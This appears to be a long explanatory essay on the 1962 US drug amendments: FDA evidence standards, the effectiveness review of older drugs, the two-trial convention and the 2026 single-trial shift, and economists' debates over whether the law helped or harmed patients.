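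The amendments required sponsors to keep records of how patients fared on an approved drug and to report to the FDA as its regulations required. Manufacturers previously had no duty to report problems with a drug once it was on sale. Kefauver gave the example of aplastic anaemia, a dangerous condition in which the bone marrow makes too few blood cells. The FDA had been unable to find out how many cases doctors had reported to a company because it could not see the company's records. Under the amendments, a sponsor that repeatedly or deliberately failed to report could lose its approval. The duty applied only to companies, so doctors did not have to report illnesses they saw in their patients.

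For factories, Congress relied on inspection rather than advance approval. A drug now counted as adulterated if the company did not make it according to "current good manufacturing practice", even if nothing was wrong with the drug itself. Companies had to register every year, and the FDA had to inspect each plant at least once every two years. Kefauver had wanted manufacturers to meet explicit standards before entering the business, as vaccine makers already did, but Congress rejected a plan to license plants and operators. A company could therefore open a plant without first proving that it was fit to make drugs. The new inspection power did not extend to price data, even though the law had begun as an inquiry into drug prices.

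The amendments moved regulation of prescription drug advertising from the Federal Trade Commission to the FDA, according to the FDA's *Part III Drugs and Foods Under 1938 Act and Its Amendments*. Advertisements had to include a brief summary of a drug's side effects, its effectiveness and when patients should not take it. They also had to print the drug's established name (its official or common name) in type at least half the size of the brand name. The FDA could require companies to submit advertisements for approval before publication only in extraordinary circumstances.

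### What the law left alone

The sponsor still designs the trials, pays for them and chooses the doctors who run them, and the FDA judges the evidence it submits. Congress specified that its rules on drug trials did not require investigators to report directly to the Secretary. The FDA therefore learns about a trial mostly from the company that hopes to sell the drug. As safeguards, the Act requires full reports, gives officials access to the sponsor's records and makes an untrue statement about an important fact a ground for withdrawing approval. These help only if someone at the FDA suspects that something is missing and looks for it.

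The evidence must show that the drug has the effect claimed on its label, so a sponsor can make its task easier by claiming less. It does not have to show that its drug is better than those already on sale. If Verafen relieves pain better than a placebo but less well than aspirin, and its label claims only that it relieves pain, it can still meet the effectiveness standard. Kefauver's proposal on patents for slightly altered drugs might have discouraged some products of this kind, but the final bill no longer included it.

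The amendments also left doctors free to prescribe drugs for uses the FDA had not approved. The FDA approves a drug for an indication, meaning a specific use, and the sponsor's evidence has to match the uses on the label. But the Act regulates what companies sell and claim, while state law governs who may prescribe. Once Verafen is on the market for pain after surgery, a doctor can prescribe it for migraine, even if nobody has tested it for that. The sponsor cannot add migraine to the label without submitting substantial evidence that Verafen works for it. But the sponsor can choose not to run a trial, for example because it expects the trial to cost more than the new claim would earn, and doctors can still prescribe Verafen for migraine.

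## What evidence counts as proof that a drug works?

In 1962 Congress required "adequate and well-controlled investigations" of new drugs but did not define the term. The FDA took eight years to issue an enforceable definition, and by then it was in court with companies whose older medicines it wanted to withdraw. The definition set standards for a good trial but did not specify how many trials a sponsor needs. For decades the FDA generally asked for two, but in February 2026 its commissioner announced that one would normally be enough.

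### Reviewing the drugs already on sale

Between 1938 and 1962, companies introduced thousands of drugs with evidence of safety alone. The two-year grace period for these drugs ended in October 1964, and the FDA then had to find out which of them worked. It had too few staff to do this itself, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, a private body that advises the US government. The Academy recruited thirty panels of experts. The project, called the Drug Efficacy Study, covered more than 3,000 products and 16,000 claims.

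The panels rated each claim separately as effective, probably effective, possibly effective or ineffective. A further category covered fixed mixtures in which not every ingredient contributed. If Verafen had gone on sale in 1955 for pain after surgery, migraine and insomnia, a panel might have rated the first claim effective, the second possibly effective and the third ineffective, and the sponsor would have had to take insomnia off the label. The FDA gave companies six months to find better evidence for a possibly effective claim and a year for a probably effective one, so the sponsor could have run a migraine trial or dropped the claim.

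The panels worked from published papers, the FDA's files and whatever the companies sent, and used their own clinical judgment where this evidence was limited. The process was quick, and they had delivered their reports by 1969. But a panel's rating did not take a drug off the market. Sales could continue until the case ended, so a company had a reason to ask for a hearing even if it expected to lose.

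In 1969, the FDA moved to take Panalba off the market. Panalba was an Upjohn Company capsule that combined the antibiotics tetracycline and novobiocin. An expert panel had found no good evidence that the mixture was better than a single antibiotic, and novobiocin could damage the blood and liver. Upjohn asked for a hearing, pointing to years of strong sales and to the many doctors who prescribed Panalba with confidence. In *Upjohn v. Finch* (1970), a federal appeals court held that neither commercial success nor acceptance by doctors is substantial evidence on its own. Upjohn had submitted no study that met the standard, so the court let the FDA act without a hearing.

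### The 1970 regulation

The FDA published its definition of an adequate and well-controlled investigation in September 1969, during the Panalba dispute, without asking for comments first. The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade body, sued, and a federal court in Delaware struck the rule down because the FDA had skipped that step. The agency republished it as a proposal, took comments and issued it again in May 1970. The association sued again and lost.

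The regulation is now section 314.126 of the drug rules. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2026) gives the purpose of a trial as separating a drug's effect from "spontaneous change in the course of the disease, placebo effect, or biased observation". All three could make Verafen look useful when it is not. Pain after an operation fades by itself. Some patients feel better just because they were given a pill. And a doctor who hopes the drug works may record a patient who has barely changed as "improved".

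Most of the regulation's requirements address one of these. The study needs a written plan that states its aim and method of analysis. The investigators must choose patients who have the condition and assign them to groups in a way that limits bias, usually at random, so that the healthier patients do not all receive the drug. They must also take steps to limit bias among patients, observers and analysts, most often by keeping all of them from knowing who received what. They need a well-defined, reliable measure of the patients' response and a statistical analysis that can show what the drug did.

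The most important requirement is a control, something to compare the drug with. The 1970 rule listed four kinds: a placebo, no treatment, another active drug, and a historical control (the known course of the disease in earlier patients). The FDA later added a fifth, a comparison of different doses.

Some types of control give stronger evidence than others. Suppose the sponsor of Verafen compares it with an established painkiller and finds no difference. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for sponsors, points out that this could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. The sponsor therefore has to show from earlier trials that the established drug reliably beats a placebo in similar patients. A historical control would give weaker evidence for Verafen, because pain after surgery varies so much between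 patients and hospitals. It is more useful for a tumour that never shrinks without treatment.

Under the regulation, a sponsor cannot win approval with uncontrolled studies alone but can use them to support controlled ones. Isolated case reports and "random experience" do not count, which excludes the 5,000 letters from satisfied doctors. The FDA can waive a requirement for a particular study if the sponsor justifies the waiver.

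A trial can be designed to meet every requirement and still produce unreliable evidence. In one example from the FDA's guide, many patients drop out of a placebo-controlled trial. Those who leave may be the ones the drug did not help, which would make the remaining results overstate its benefit. In another, patients notice an effect of the drug, work out which group they are in, and try harder on a walking test. A very large trial can also detect a difference too small for any patient to care about. Since the 1980s, federal courts have accepted the FDA's view that a drug's effect must be clinically meaningful.

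All of this leaves much to judgment, and FDA tried to reduce the guesswork for sponsors. The preamble to its rewritten application rules, *New drug and antibiotic regulations*, mentions 25 clinical guidelines that the agency prepared in the middle and late 1970s on designing trials for different classes of drugs.

### Could the FDA refuse a hearing?

Hynson, Westcott and Dunning sold Lutrexin for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and period pain. A Drug Efficacy Study panel did not find the company's claims persuasive. Hynson sent the FDA a list of published papers, one unpublished study and a sample of letters from doctors. The FDA decided that none of this met the regulation, refused a hearing and withdrew the drug's approval. A federal appeals court ruled that Hynson was entitled to a hearing, and the government took the case to the Supreme Court.

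In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott and Dunning* (1973) the Court upheld the regulation as a sound reading of the 1962 law. It called doctors' impressions of a drug "treacherous", however fervently held. It also upheld, in principle, the FDA's refusal of hearings. The Act gives a company the opportunity for a hearing, but the company can win there only by producing adequate and well-controlled investigations, so the FDA may decide without a hearing if the company's own papers show conclusively that it has none. The justices added that the agency could never clear the market of ineffective drugs if it had to hold a hearing on every product the panels had questioned.

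Hynson still got its hearing, because a majority of the justices thought its submission was good enough to deserve one. The Court also limited denials without a hearing to cases where a study plainly breaks a precise requirement. It is usually easy to see from the file whether a study had a control group, but experts can disagree about whether its method of choosing patients was suitable, and the company is entitled to argue about that. The FDA's rule on hearings keeps this distinction. The FDA says a company that requests a hearing on effectiveness must rely on studies that meet "all of the precise requirements" of section 314.126, unless it has a waiver.

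Before *Hynson*, a company could hope to keep an unproven drug on sale for the length of a hearing. Afterwards, it needed at least one plausible study to get a hearing. Some companies also claimed that their old products needed no approval because experts generally recognised them as safe and effective, which meant they were not "new drugs" under the law. The Court held that general recognition must rest on the same kind of studies that an application for approval would need.

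The review of the old drugs was nevertheless slow, which benefited their makers, who kept selling them. The American Public Health Association sued the FDA over the delay, and in 1972 a federal judge ordered the agency to finish within about four years, but it missed the deadline. By 1984, twenty-two years after the law and eighteen years after the Academy was hired, the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 not effective, and 167 were still pending.

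Some companies used the time to run trials they had never needed before. Others dropped the weakest claims from their labels, changed a formula or gave up a product that no longer sold well. Many asked for hearings or went to court, and kept selling their drugs in the meantime. Well into the 2010s, doctors could still prescribe Donnatal, an irritable bowel drug that combines a barbiturate with plant extracts, under a label that gave the FDA's rating as "possibly" effective.

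Nearly a third of the products, 1,051 in all, were rated "not effective." The rating covered both drugs that trials had shown to be useless and drugs whose makers had no adequate trial to offer. The law puts the burden of persuasion on the maker, so it treats the two alike. The figure is often quoted as evidence of how many useless drugs were on sale before 1962, but some of the 1,051 may have done some good. Nobody had shown that they did, and in some cases the maker did not think it worth paying to find out.

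### Why two trials?

The 1962 definition uses the plural "investigations". In its 2019 draft guidance for sponsors, the FDA said it had interpreted this as generally requiring at least two trials, "each convincing on its own". It wanted more than one because a positive result from a single trial could be a fluke.

Researchers usually accept a 2.5% false-positive rate, which is the chance that a drug with no effect will appear to work. Sponsors often aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance that the trial will detect a real effect. Suppose companies bring 10,000 candidate drugs to final trials and only 1,000 work.

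Suppose companies test 10,000 drugs, of which 1,000 work. In each trial, a working drug has an 80% chance of passing and a useless one has a 2.5% chance. If the FDA requires one positive trial, 800 working drugs and 225 useless ones reach the market, so 78% of the drugs on the market work. If it requires two, 640 working drugs and about six useless ones reach the market, so about 99% work.

| | One positive trial | Two positive trials |
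|---|---|---|
| Working drugs approved, out of 1,000 | 800 | 640 |
| Useless drugs approved, out of 9,000 | 225 | about 6 |
| Share of approved drugs that work | 78% | 99% |
| Share of working drugs refused | 20% | 36% |

Requiring a second trial nearly eliminates wrong approvals due to chance but almost doubles wrong refusals. Going back to one trial would give patients 160 more drugs that work and about 219 more that do not. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how serious the disease is, what other treatments patients have, and how much harm a useless drug does.

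How much a positive trial proves depends heavily on how many candidate drugs work. If half of them do, 97% of drugs approved after one positive trial are effective, and requiring a second trial adds little. If almost none do, most drugs that pass a single trial pass by chance.

Two trials are also an inefficient way to guard against chance results. The sponsor could instead put all the patients into one trial of double the size, with the same overall false-positive rate of 6 in 10,000. On the usual statistical assumptions, that trial would miss about 23% of working drugs instead of 36%. But these figures don't account for design flaws, which in a single trial would affect every patient's result.

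Repeating a trial helps guard against a hidden flaw only if the second trial is designed differently. Suppose Verafen causes a dry mouth, so that patients guess they are on the real drug and report less pain. The chance that two identical trials would both come out positive is then far higher than 6 in 10,000. The 2026 draft notes that two trials of different design may be more persuasive than an exact repetition because one hidden flaw is less likely to affect both.

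The convention also gave weaker protection if a sponsor could keep running trials. If a sponsor runs three trials and may count the best two, the chance of a useless drug passing triples to about 18 in 10,000. The Act's requirement for full reports is supposed to prevent this, and the FDA says it weighs every relevant trial. A well-run trial that finds no effect can therefore count against two positive ones.

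### Surrogate endpoints

The first major loosening of the standard concerned what a trial has to measure. Trials normally measure how patients feel, how well they function or whether they survive, which can take years for a slow disease. A surrogate endpoint is a substitute, such as a blood count or tumour size, that researchers can measure sooner and expect to predict the real benefit.

In December 1992, after years of pressure from people with AIDS, the FDA issued a rule on accelerated approval. For serious diseases, a sponsor could win approval by showing an effect on a surrogate that was "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The sponsor then had to confirm the benefit in a further trial, and the FDA could withdraw the drug if that trial failed or never happened. The FDA stresses in its guide that the substantial evidence standard still applies. The sponsor has to prove the effect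 on the surrogate as firmly as it would otherwise have to prove the benefit to patients, but it can remain uncertain at approval whether that effect will lead to the benefit.

A drug can improve a surrogate measure and still increase deaths. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether two such drugs, encainide and flecainide, reduced deaths. Investigators admitted only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo.

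Approving a drug based on lab results rather than survival can also go very well. The FDA approved imatinib for a form of leukaemia in 2001 based on blood counts. Prasad and Makary (2026) note in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the drop in deaths after doctors adopted the drug shows up in national cancer statistics.

Requiring a later trial helps only if the FDA can act on the result. In 2011 it gave accelerated approval to Makena, a hormone injection against premature birth, because one trial had found fewer births before 37 weeks. The confirmatory trial, reported in 2019, found that the drug neither reduced such births nor helped the babies. The FDA proposed withdrawing Makena in 2020, but the company asked for a hearing, and the drug stayed on sale until April 2023.

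If the FDA regards a surrogate as validated, meaning that earlier trials have shown it to predict a benefit, it can grant ordinary approval without requiring the sponsor to confirm the benefit later. This route has become common in cancer. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports a *JAMA* study which found that most approvals for adult cancers over two decades were ordinary approvals for new uses of existing drugs, based on surrogates.

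### One trial and confirmatory evidence

In 1997, the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act changed the definition of substantial evidence to let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled investigation with confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials. The sponsor can obtain the confirmatory evidence before or after the trial. The FDA must decide, "based on relevant science", that the evidence is enough to establish effectiveness, and it can still require a second trial.

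The 2026 draft treats well-controlled trials in a closely related disease, or of similar drugs, as the strongest confirmatory evidence. Suppose the FDA has approved Verafen for pain after abdominal surgery based on two trials, and the sponsor now wants to add pain after dental surgery. One dental trial may be enough, because the cause of the pain and the way the drug acts on it are much the same as in the earlier trials. Those trials would be weaker evidence for migraine, which has a different cause. The FDA will sometimes also accept laboratory evidence of how the drug acts, for example when a single faulty gene causes a disease and the drug corrects the fault. For a fatal illness, it may use records of how long untreated patients live.

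By the time anyone proposed abandoning the two-trial rule, most approvals no longer followed it. According to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026), an Associated Press report, about 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs in the preceding five years were approved on a single study. Cancer specialists had adopted single trials earlier than most. In BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, a cancer-drug developer named Hege recalled arguing in the 1990s about whether she needed one trial or two, and said she had not run two for an approval since.

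*Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examines all the novel drugs the FDA approved from 2016 to 2024 and the 6,763 studies linked to them. From 2017 on, approvals were most often supported by a single study. The share of studies funded by industry rose, and sponsors took longer on average to post their results than the one year the law allows. Kaplan worries about the strength of the evidence. The number of studies alone cannot show that the evidence got weaker, because one large trial can be more informative than two small ones. But outsiders have less to check when an approval rests on one industry-funded trial whose results are posted late.

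### The 2026 announcement

In February 2026, Prasad and Makary announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA would now, by default, base approval of a new product on one adequate and well-controlled study plus confirmatory evidence. Makary was then FDA commissioner, and Prasad ran the FDA centre that oversees vaccines and other biological products.

They accept that for inert substances, a second trial cuts false positives from 250 in 10,000 to 6, because a company "must be lucky twice". But they object that companies no longer test inert substances. Developers now know much more about how a drug acts before they begin a large trial, so more of the candidates should work and a second trial adds less. They also argue that two trials with poor controls or badly chosen endpoints prove nothing, and that reviewers with only one trial to read will read it more closely. They cite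 estimates that a pivotal trial, one designed to support approval, costs $30 million to $150 million, and they expect a surge in drug development.

The claim about biology is the weak point. It fits imatinib, whose makers knew which faulty protein they were blocking. But the drugs for irregular heartbeats also had a convincing rationale, and only a large trial with deaths as the endpoint showed that it was wrong. Prasad and Makary allow for such cases by saying that the FDA may still ask for two studies if a drug's mechanism is vague or nonspecific, if the outcome is short-term or a surrogate, or if the trial has some other deficiency. Those conditions could cover a great many drugs, probably including Verafen, since pain after surgery is short-lived and hard to measure.

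Janet Woodcock, who led the FDA's drug centre for more than twenty years, supported the change. She told the Associated Press that it would mainly affect common diseases, because the FDA already approved drugs for cancers and rare diseases on one trial. The case for accepting more uncertainty is weaker for common diseases, because companies can more easily find enough patients for a second trial and patients often have other treatments to use while they wait.

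Critics objected to both the single-trial policy and the way the FDA introduced it. European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* quotes Deva Puranam, a former head of quality investigations at the drug company Viatris, who feared that "outlier results" would pass for breakthroughs. He wanted any single trial to be larger and more rigorous, and later confirmatory studies to be mandatory and enforceable. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that former senior FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. The FDA normally changes its advice to sponsors by publishing a draft and inviting comments, but it published this change as a journal article.

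Neither man stayed long enough to carry it out. Prasad left in April and Makary in May, as Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, records. In June the FDA published the revised draft guide, and this is a more cautious document. It no longer describes two trials as the general requirement. It also does not call one trial the default. It sets out two ways to succeed with a single trial:

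- The trial is adequate and well controlled, and the sponsor also has strong confirmatory evidence, generally from other well-controlled trials of related diseases or products.
- The sponsor lacks such evidence, but the trial itself is "highly persuasive", in which case results from early small trials may be enough to confirm it.

A highly persuasive trial should enrol a broad range of patients at several sites, measure something that matters, such as death or irreversible illness, and give consistent results across different groups of patients. According to the draft, if a drug was unlikely to work in the first place, for example because nobody understands the disease well, a single trial at the usual 2.5% false-positive rate may let through too many false positives. This is the same problem as in the table, where only one candidate in ten works. For grave diseases without a good treatment,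 however, the FDA may accept a higher false-positive rate than usual.

The draft also warns sponsors who hope to save money that one trial may have enough patients to prove that a drug works but too few to show that it is safe, in which case they need a larger trial or another one. Verafen's first trial, with three liver injuries against one, had this problem.

Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance* (2026) concludes that the draft "does not explicitly endorse a single trial default", although the health department described one good trial with confirmatory evidence as generally sufficient "in many cases". It also reports that the acting commissioner wrote in a letter that an earlier article by Prasad and Makary had not communicated FDA policy, and that such policy appears in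 the agency's guidance database. The letter did not discuss the one-trial article, but the same reasoning seems to apply to it.

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) describes the draft as a bigger shift that could put the burden on the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. In meetings with sponsors, FDA officials who want another trial may well have to explain what is wrong with the first. But this would not change the burden of persuasion in the statute, and guidance does not bind the FDA or anyone else.

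The FDA invited comments on the draft guide until 22 September 2026, and in late August its website still marked the draft "Not for implementation". When the new version is final, the FDA plans to withdraw its 1998 guidance, which explained the one-trial option after Congress created it.

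## Did the 1962 rules help or harm patients?

Few people dispute that after 1962 drug companies introduced far fewer new medicines in the United States, or that some medicines reached American patients years later than British patients. But economists and regulators have argued since the early 1970s about how much of the decline the law caused and whether the missing drugs were worth having.

### Visible and invisible victims

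When a regulator wrongly approves a drug, reporters can often find the people it hurt. Newspapers printed photographs of the children thalidomide had harmed. Suppose instead that the FDA takes two years longer than necessary to approve a heart drug that would prevent 5,000 deaths a year. Ten thousand people die whom the drug would have saved, and their families never find out. *Peltzman Revisited* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls these people an "invisible graveyard" and argues that overlooking them biases decisions towards delay.

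FDA officials have felt pressure from Congress to be cautious about approving drugs. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the agency in the mid-1970s, said he could not find any case of a congressional committee investigating it for failing to approve a drug. He said hearings criticising its approvals had been too frequent to count.

But the harm from wrongly approved drugs can go unnoticed too. Thalidomide's victims stood out because the birth defects were rare. The heart-rhythm drugs of the 1980s killed people who already had heart disease, so the disease appeared to be the cause until a placebo-controlled trial showed that the drugs increased deaths. Without controlled trials, a regulator can miss deaths caused by harmful drugs as well as deaths among patients waiting for effective ones.

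Patients waiting for a drug to be approved can also draw public attention, as people with AIDS did when they protested outside the FDA's offices in the late 1980s.

### Peltzman's estimate

Sam Peltzman of the University of California, Los Angeles, was the first economist to put a figure on the law's costs and benefits. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), he counted new chemical entities, which are drugs made of a single chemical that nobody has sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

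To find out how many would have appeared without the law, he assumed that companies want more drugs to sell when the market is growing, and that each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have. In simplified form, his equation was:

n = a + bX + cP − kN

Here n is the number of new drugs in a year, X measures prescriptions sold about two years earlier, P measures spending on doctors in the same period as X, and N is the number of drugs companies have already introduced. He estimated a, b, c and k from the years 1948 to 1962 and used the equation to predict n for the years after 1962. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, roughly 25 more than companies introduced. He attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

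Losing useless drugs would not hurt patients, so Peltzman also had to estimate what the missing drugs were worth. He used consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. If a patient would pay $5 for a prescription of Verafen and the price is $3, the surplus is $2. But a patient misled by an advertisement might also be willing to pay $5 for a drug that doesn't work. Peltzman reasoned that doctors would eventually notice, so if companies had been selling many useless drugs before 1962, those drugs should have lost customers over time.

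He found little sign of this. New drugs from 1960 to 1962 averaged 8.3% of prescriptions in their class a year after launch, and the same share three years later. Their prices fell slightly relative to older drugs. From these figures he estimated that one year's new drugs gave buyers a real surplus of $43 million in their first year on sale, and that buyers wasted only $0.4 million because of exaggerated claims. For drugs introduced after the law, the surplus was $9.9 million.

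Because drugs stay on sale for years, Peltzman added up the future consumer surplus lost when the law kept new drugs off the market, discounting it by 10% a year. He estimated that each year's missing drugs cost consumers $300 million to $400 million. He added about $50 million because fewer new competitors meant slightly higher prices. The law's savings on ineffective drugs were trivial by his main method and at most $100 million to $150 million by a more pessimistic one. He concluded that the law was like a tax of 5% to 10% on the $5 billion Americans spent each year on prescriptions. He covered safety in a longer study, and said that including it made the estimated loss larger.

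### Did the law screen out bad drugs?

Peltzman checked his results against expert opinion. The American Medical Association had evaluated 80 of the new drugs from 1960–62 and 94 of those from 1964–70. Peltzman counted a drug as ineffective if the Association said so or found the evidence inconclusive, which was true of eight of the earlier drugs and two of the later ones. Another eight of the earlier drugs and seven of the later ones seemed to have a cheaper substitute. Together, these two groups fell from 20% of the evaluated drugs to just under 10%.

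A pattern at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in fifteen, and Peltzman judged it too weak to show an improvement. He also found that waste took up about a third of the surplus both before and after the law. Illinois and California listed the drugs they would pay for under public assistance, and neither was more likely to list a drug introduced after 1962 than an earlier one. Peltzman concluded that his data would have looked much the same if Congress had set an arbitrary quota on new drugs.

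This conclusion depends on who carries the burden of persuasion. Peltzman required strong evidence that the law had improved the mix of drugs, and when the evidence was inconclusive he decided against the law. A defender of the law could point out that the share of drugs the Association thought ineffective or unproven fell from one in ten to one in fifty, and ask Peltzman to show that the drop was due to chance.

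A more serious problem is that he assumes four years of ordinary use shows how useful a drug is. A useless drug for a condition that gets better on its own, such as pain after surgery, can sell as steadily as a good one. Upjohn's Panalba had sold well for years.

Peltzman had some evidence that doctors do learn. The 16 doubtful drugs from before 1962 lost an average of 12.9% of their market share each year, while the share of new drugs as a whole held steady. So doctors could recognise some poor drugs. But experts had also criticised these drugs in print, and the test cannot detect useless drugs that nobody had yet exposed.

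Peltzman also excluded combinations of existing drugs from most of his calculations, because the data on them gave contradictory results. The Association was highly critical of such products. Combinations made up about 80% of a class of lesser new products. The number of products introduced in this class fell from 298 a year before the law to 94 a year afterwards. In the law's favour, Peltzman assumed that buyers gained nothing from these products. But he did not estimate how much money buyers had wasted on them, and the effectiveness rule may have saved the most money there.

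### Other explanations for the decline

The number of new drugs each year was already falling before the law passed, from a peak of 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. The later average of 16 is about 40% below 27, whereas Peltzman's longer comparison gives a fall of 60%. Peltzman replied that his equation accounted for the earlier fall and predicted a recovery that never came. But he had estimated the equation from only fifteen years of data, and it included no measure of how hard it was to discover a new drug.

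Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, reviewed the rival explanations for the decline in new drugs. Schmidt had argued that the number of "truly important" drugs had been roughly stable for 22 years and that only minor drugs had declined. Grabowski and his co-authors replied that most academic lists of important drugs, and at least one earlier FDA list, also showed a decline. New chemical entities from 1957–61 accounted for 20% of drug sales at the end of that period, and those from 1967–71 for only 5.5%. Sales are an imperfect measure of medical importance, since a cure for a rare disease will not sell much, but there was no reason to think that companies had turned towards rare diseases.

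The FDA also argued that researchers had already made the easy discoveries. The 1950s had produced antibiotics, tranquillisers and drugs for high blood pressure, and the diseases that remained were harder to understand. New drugs were also becoming scarcer in England, France and Germany. Another economist, Stanley Lebergott, thought that thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors so badly that fewer novel drugs would have appeared even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". A scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly suggested that better methods of testing for harm had made research more expensive, and that companies would have adopted them without any law.

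To separate these causes from regulation, Grabowski and his co-authors compared the United States with the United Kingdom. British companies had the same science and had seen thalidomide's effects at home. Britain began reviewing the safety of drugs before sale in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. If scarcer discoveries or fear caused the decline, it should have been about as steep in both countries.

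The table shows how many new chemical entities each country's industry discovered and introduced at home for every million dollars it had spent on research, in 1963 dollars.

| Period | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

By the late 1960s, the number of new drugs per research dollar had fallen to about a sixth of its 1960–61 level in the United States and about a third in Britain. If the American figure had fallen only as much as the British one, it would have been about twice as high. More detailed comparisons gave similar results. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3 over the law's first decade. This accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

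To keep their estimate low, they treated the whole British decline as unrelated to regulation, although Britain had tightened its own rules in 1963 and British companies also had to satisfy the FDA if they wanted to sell in America. The study's main weakness is that it had British figures for only two years before 1962, so an unusual year could distort the comparison. Even so, it supports the view that the law made new drugs considerably more expensive to develop, but that Peltzman was probably wrong to blame it for the whole American decline.

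### The drug lag

William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs that became available in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971. He found that nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States. Critics of the FDA called the delay in drugs reaching American patients the drug lag.

Wardell and Louis Lasagna, another pharmacologist at Rochester, surveyed 15 large companies and found that only 7.1% of the drugs for which these companies had filed plans for human trials between 1963 and 1967 had won approval by April 1974. In the 1950s, by one estimate, about a third of drugs that entered human trials had reached the market. The National Science Foundation paid for the two men's later report with colleagues on how to measure the effects of regulation, *Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Lasagna, Wardell and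 colleagues, 1978).

Part of the lag came from how the FDA applied the law. The agency usually refused to accept foreign trials as proof, so a company with good British evidence had to repeat the trials in America. The average approval time for a new drug also rose, from about seven months in 1962 to about 27 months after 1967. American companies responded by launching more of their own discoveries in Britain first.

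The lag harmed some patients and protected others. British doctors were using beta-blockers, which slow the heart, for high blood pressure years before the FDA approved one for that purpose in 1976. One of these drugs, practolol, went on sale in Britain in 1970 but never in the United States. By the mid-1970s doctors had found that it could damage the eyes, sometimes causing blindness, and its maker withdrew it from general use. In a count of the drugs that Britain had first, practolol appears as an American loss until 1975, although American patients were better off without it.

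### What large trials found

The strongest evidence for the effectiveness rule comes from drugs that looked good but failed when properly tested. Recent failures are more informative than the 1,051 products that the Drug Efficacy Study rated not effective, because companies ran trials of the recent drugs.

In January 2017 the FDA published 22 case studies of products that did well in mid-stage trials, which usually involve up to a few hundred patients, and then failed in larger ones. The larger trial failed to confirm that the product worked in 14 cases, found a safety problem in one, and did both in seven. One of the drugs was torcetrapib, which raised "good" cholesterol and was expected by many cardiologists to prevent heart attacks. Pfizer, its maker, tested it in about 15,000 people and stopped the trial in December 2006 because more patients were dying on torcetrapib than in the comparison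 group.

If companies could have sold torcetrapib based on its cholesterol results, doctors would have given it to people already at high risk of heart disease, so the extra deaths would have been hard to notice. Peltzman's method would probably have counted it as a success, at least for a while. But the FDA chose these 22 cases because the large trials failed, so we can't use them to estimate how often early results mislead. A full assessment would also include the drugs that patients had to wait for while large trials confirmed what everyone already thought.

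Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, defends the FDA on different grounds in his book *Reputation and Power* (2010). He argues that the agency's power rests on its reputation among doctors, companies and the public. Patients and their doctors can't test a new drug themselves, but if they believe that the FDA rejects bad drugs, they will be more willing to try the ones it approves. Without a regulator they trusted, they might reasonably distrust all new drugs, including the good ones, and companies would have less reason to develop them.

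Peltzman had considered this possibility, writing that if FDA approval reassured buyers, the law might have increased demand for new drugs by more than it raised their cost. He found that it had not. New drugs sold at about the same price relative to older ones as before the law, but took a smaller share of their markets. This counts against an immediate gain in trust, but it is a weaker test of Carpenter's argument, which concerns a reputation the agency built over decades that may have raised confidence in old and new drugs alike. No country with modern medicine has gone without such a regulator long enough to provide a comparison.

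Carpenter's history shows that FDA reviewers were already asking about effectiveness in the 1950s, which also complicates the comparison of drugs before and after 1962. If the agency was becoming stricter before Congress acted, regulation may have caused part of the fall between 1959 and 1962 too. The total effect of regulation would then be larger than the effect of the 1962 law, and harder to assign to any one year.

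### Fees and deadlines

Congress tried to shorten the delay without lowering the standard of proof. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee when they apply to sell a drug, and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would finish 90% of ordinary reviews within twelve months and 90% of reviews of the most promising drugs within six.

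Unlike under the 1938 Act, a company still cannot sell its drug if the FDA misses one of these deadlines. The pressure on the FDA to meet them comes from Congress, which has to renew the fees every five years, and from companies that would object to paying for slow reviews. The current fees run until the end of September 2027.

Approvals became faster. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) estimated the economic gains from earlier access and converted them into the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. It put the harm at no more than about 56,000 life-years, based on drugs that companies submitted under the new system and later withdrew for safety reasons. On these figures, faster review was worthwhile unless a life-year lost to a bad drug counts for more than about three times as much as one gained from a good drug.

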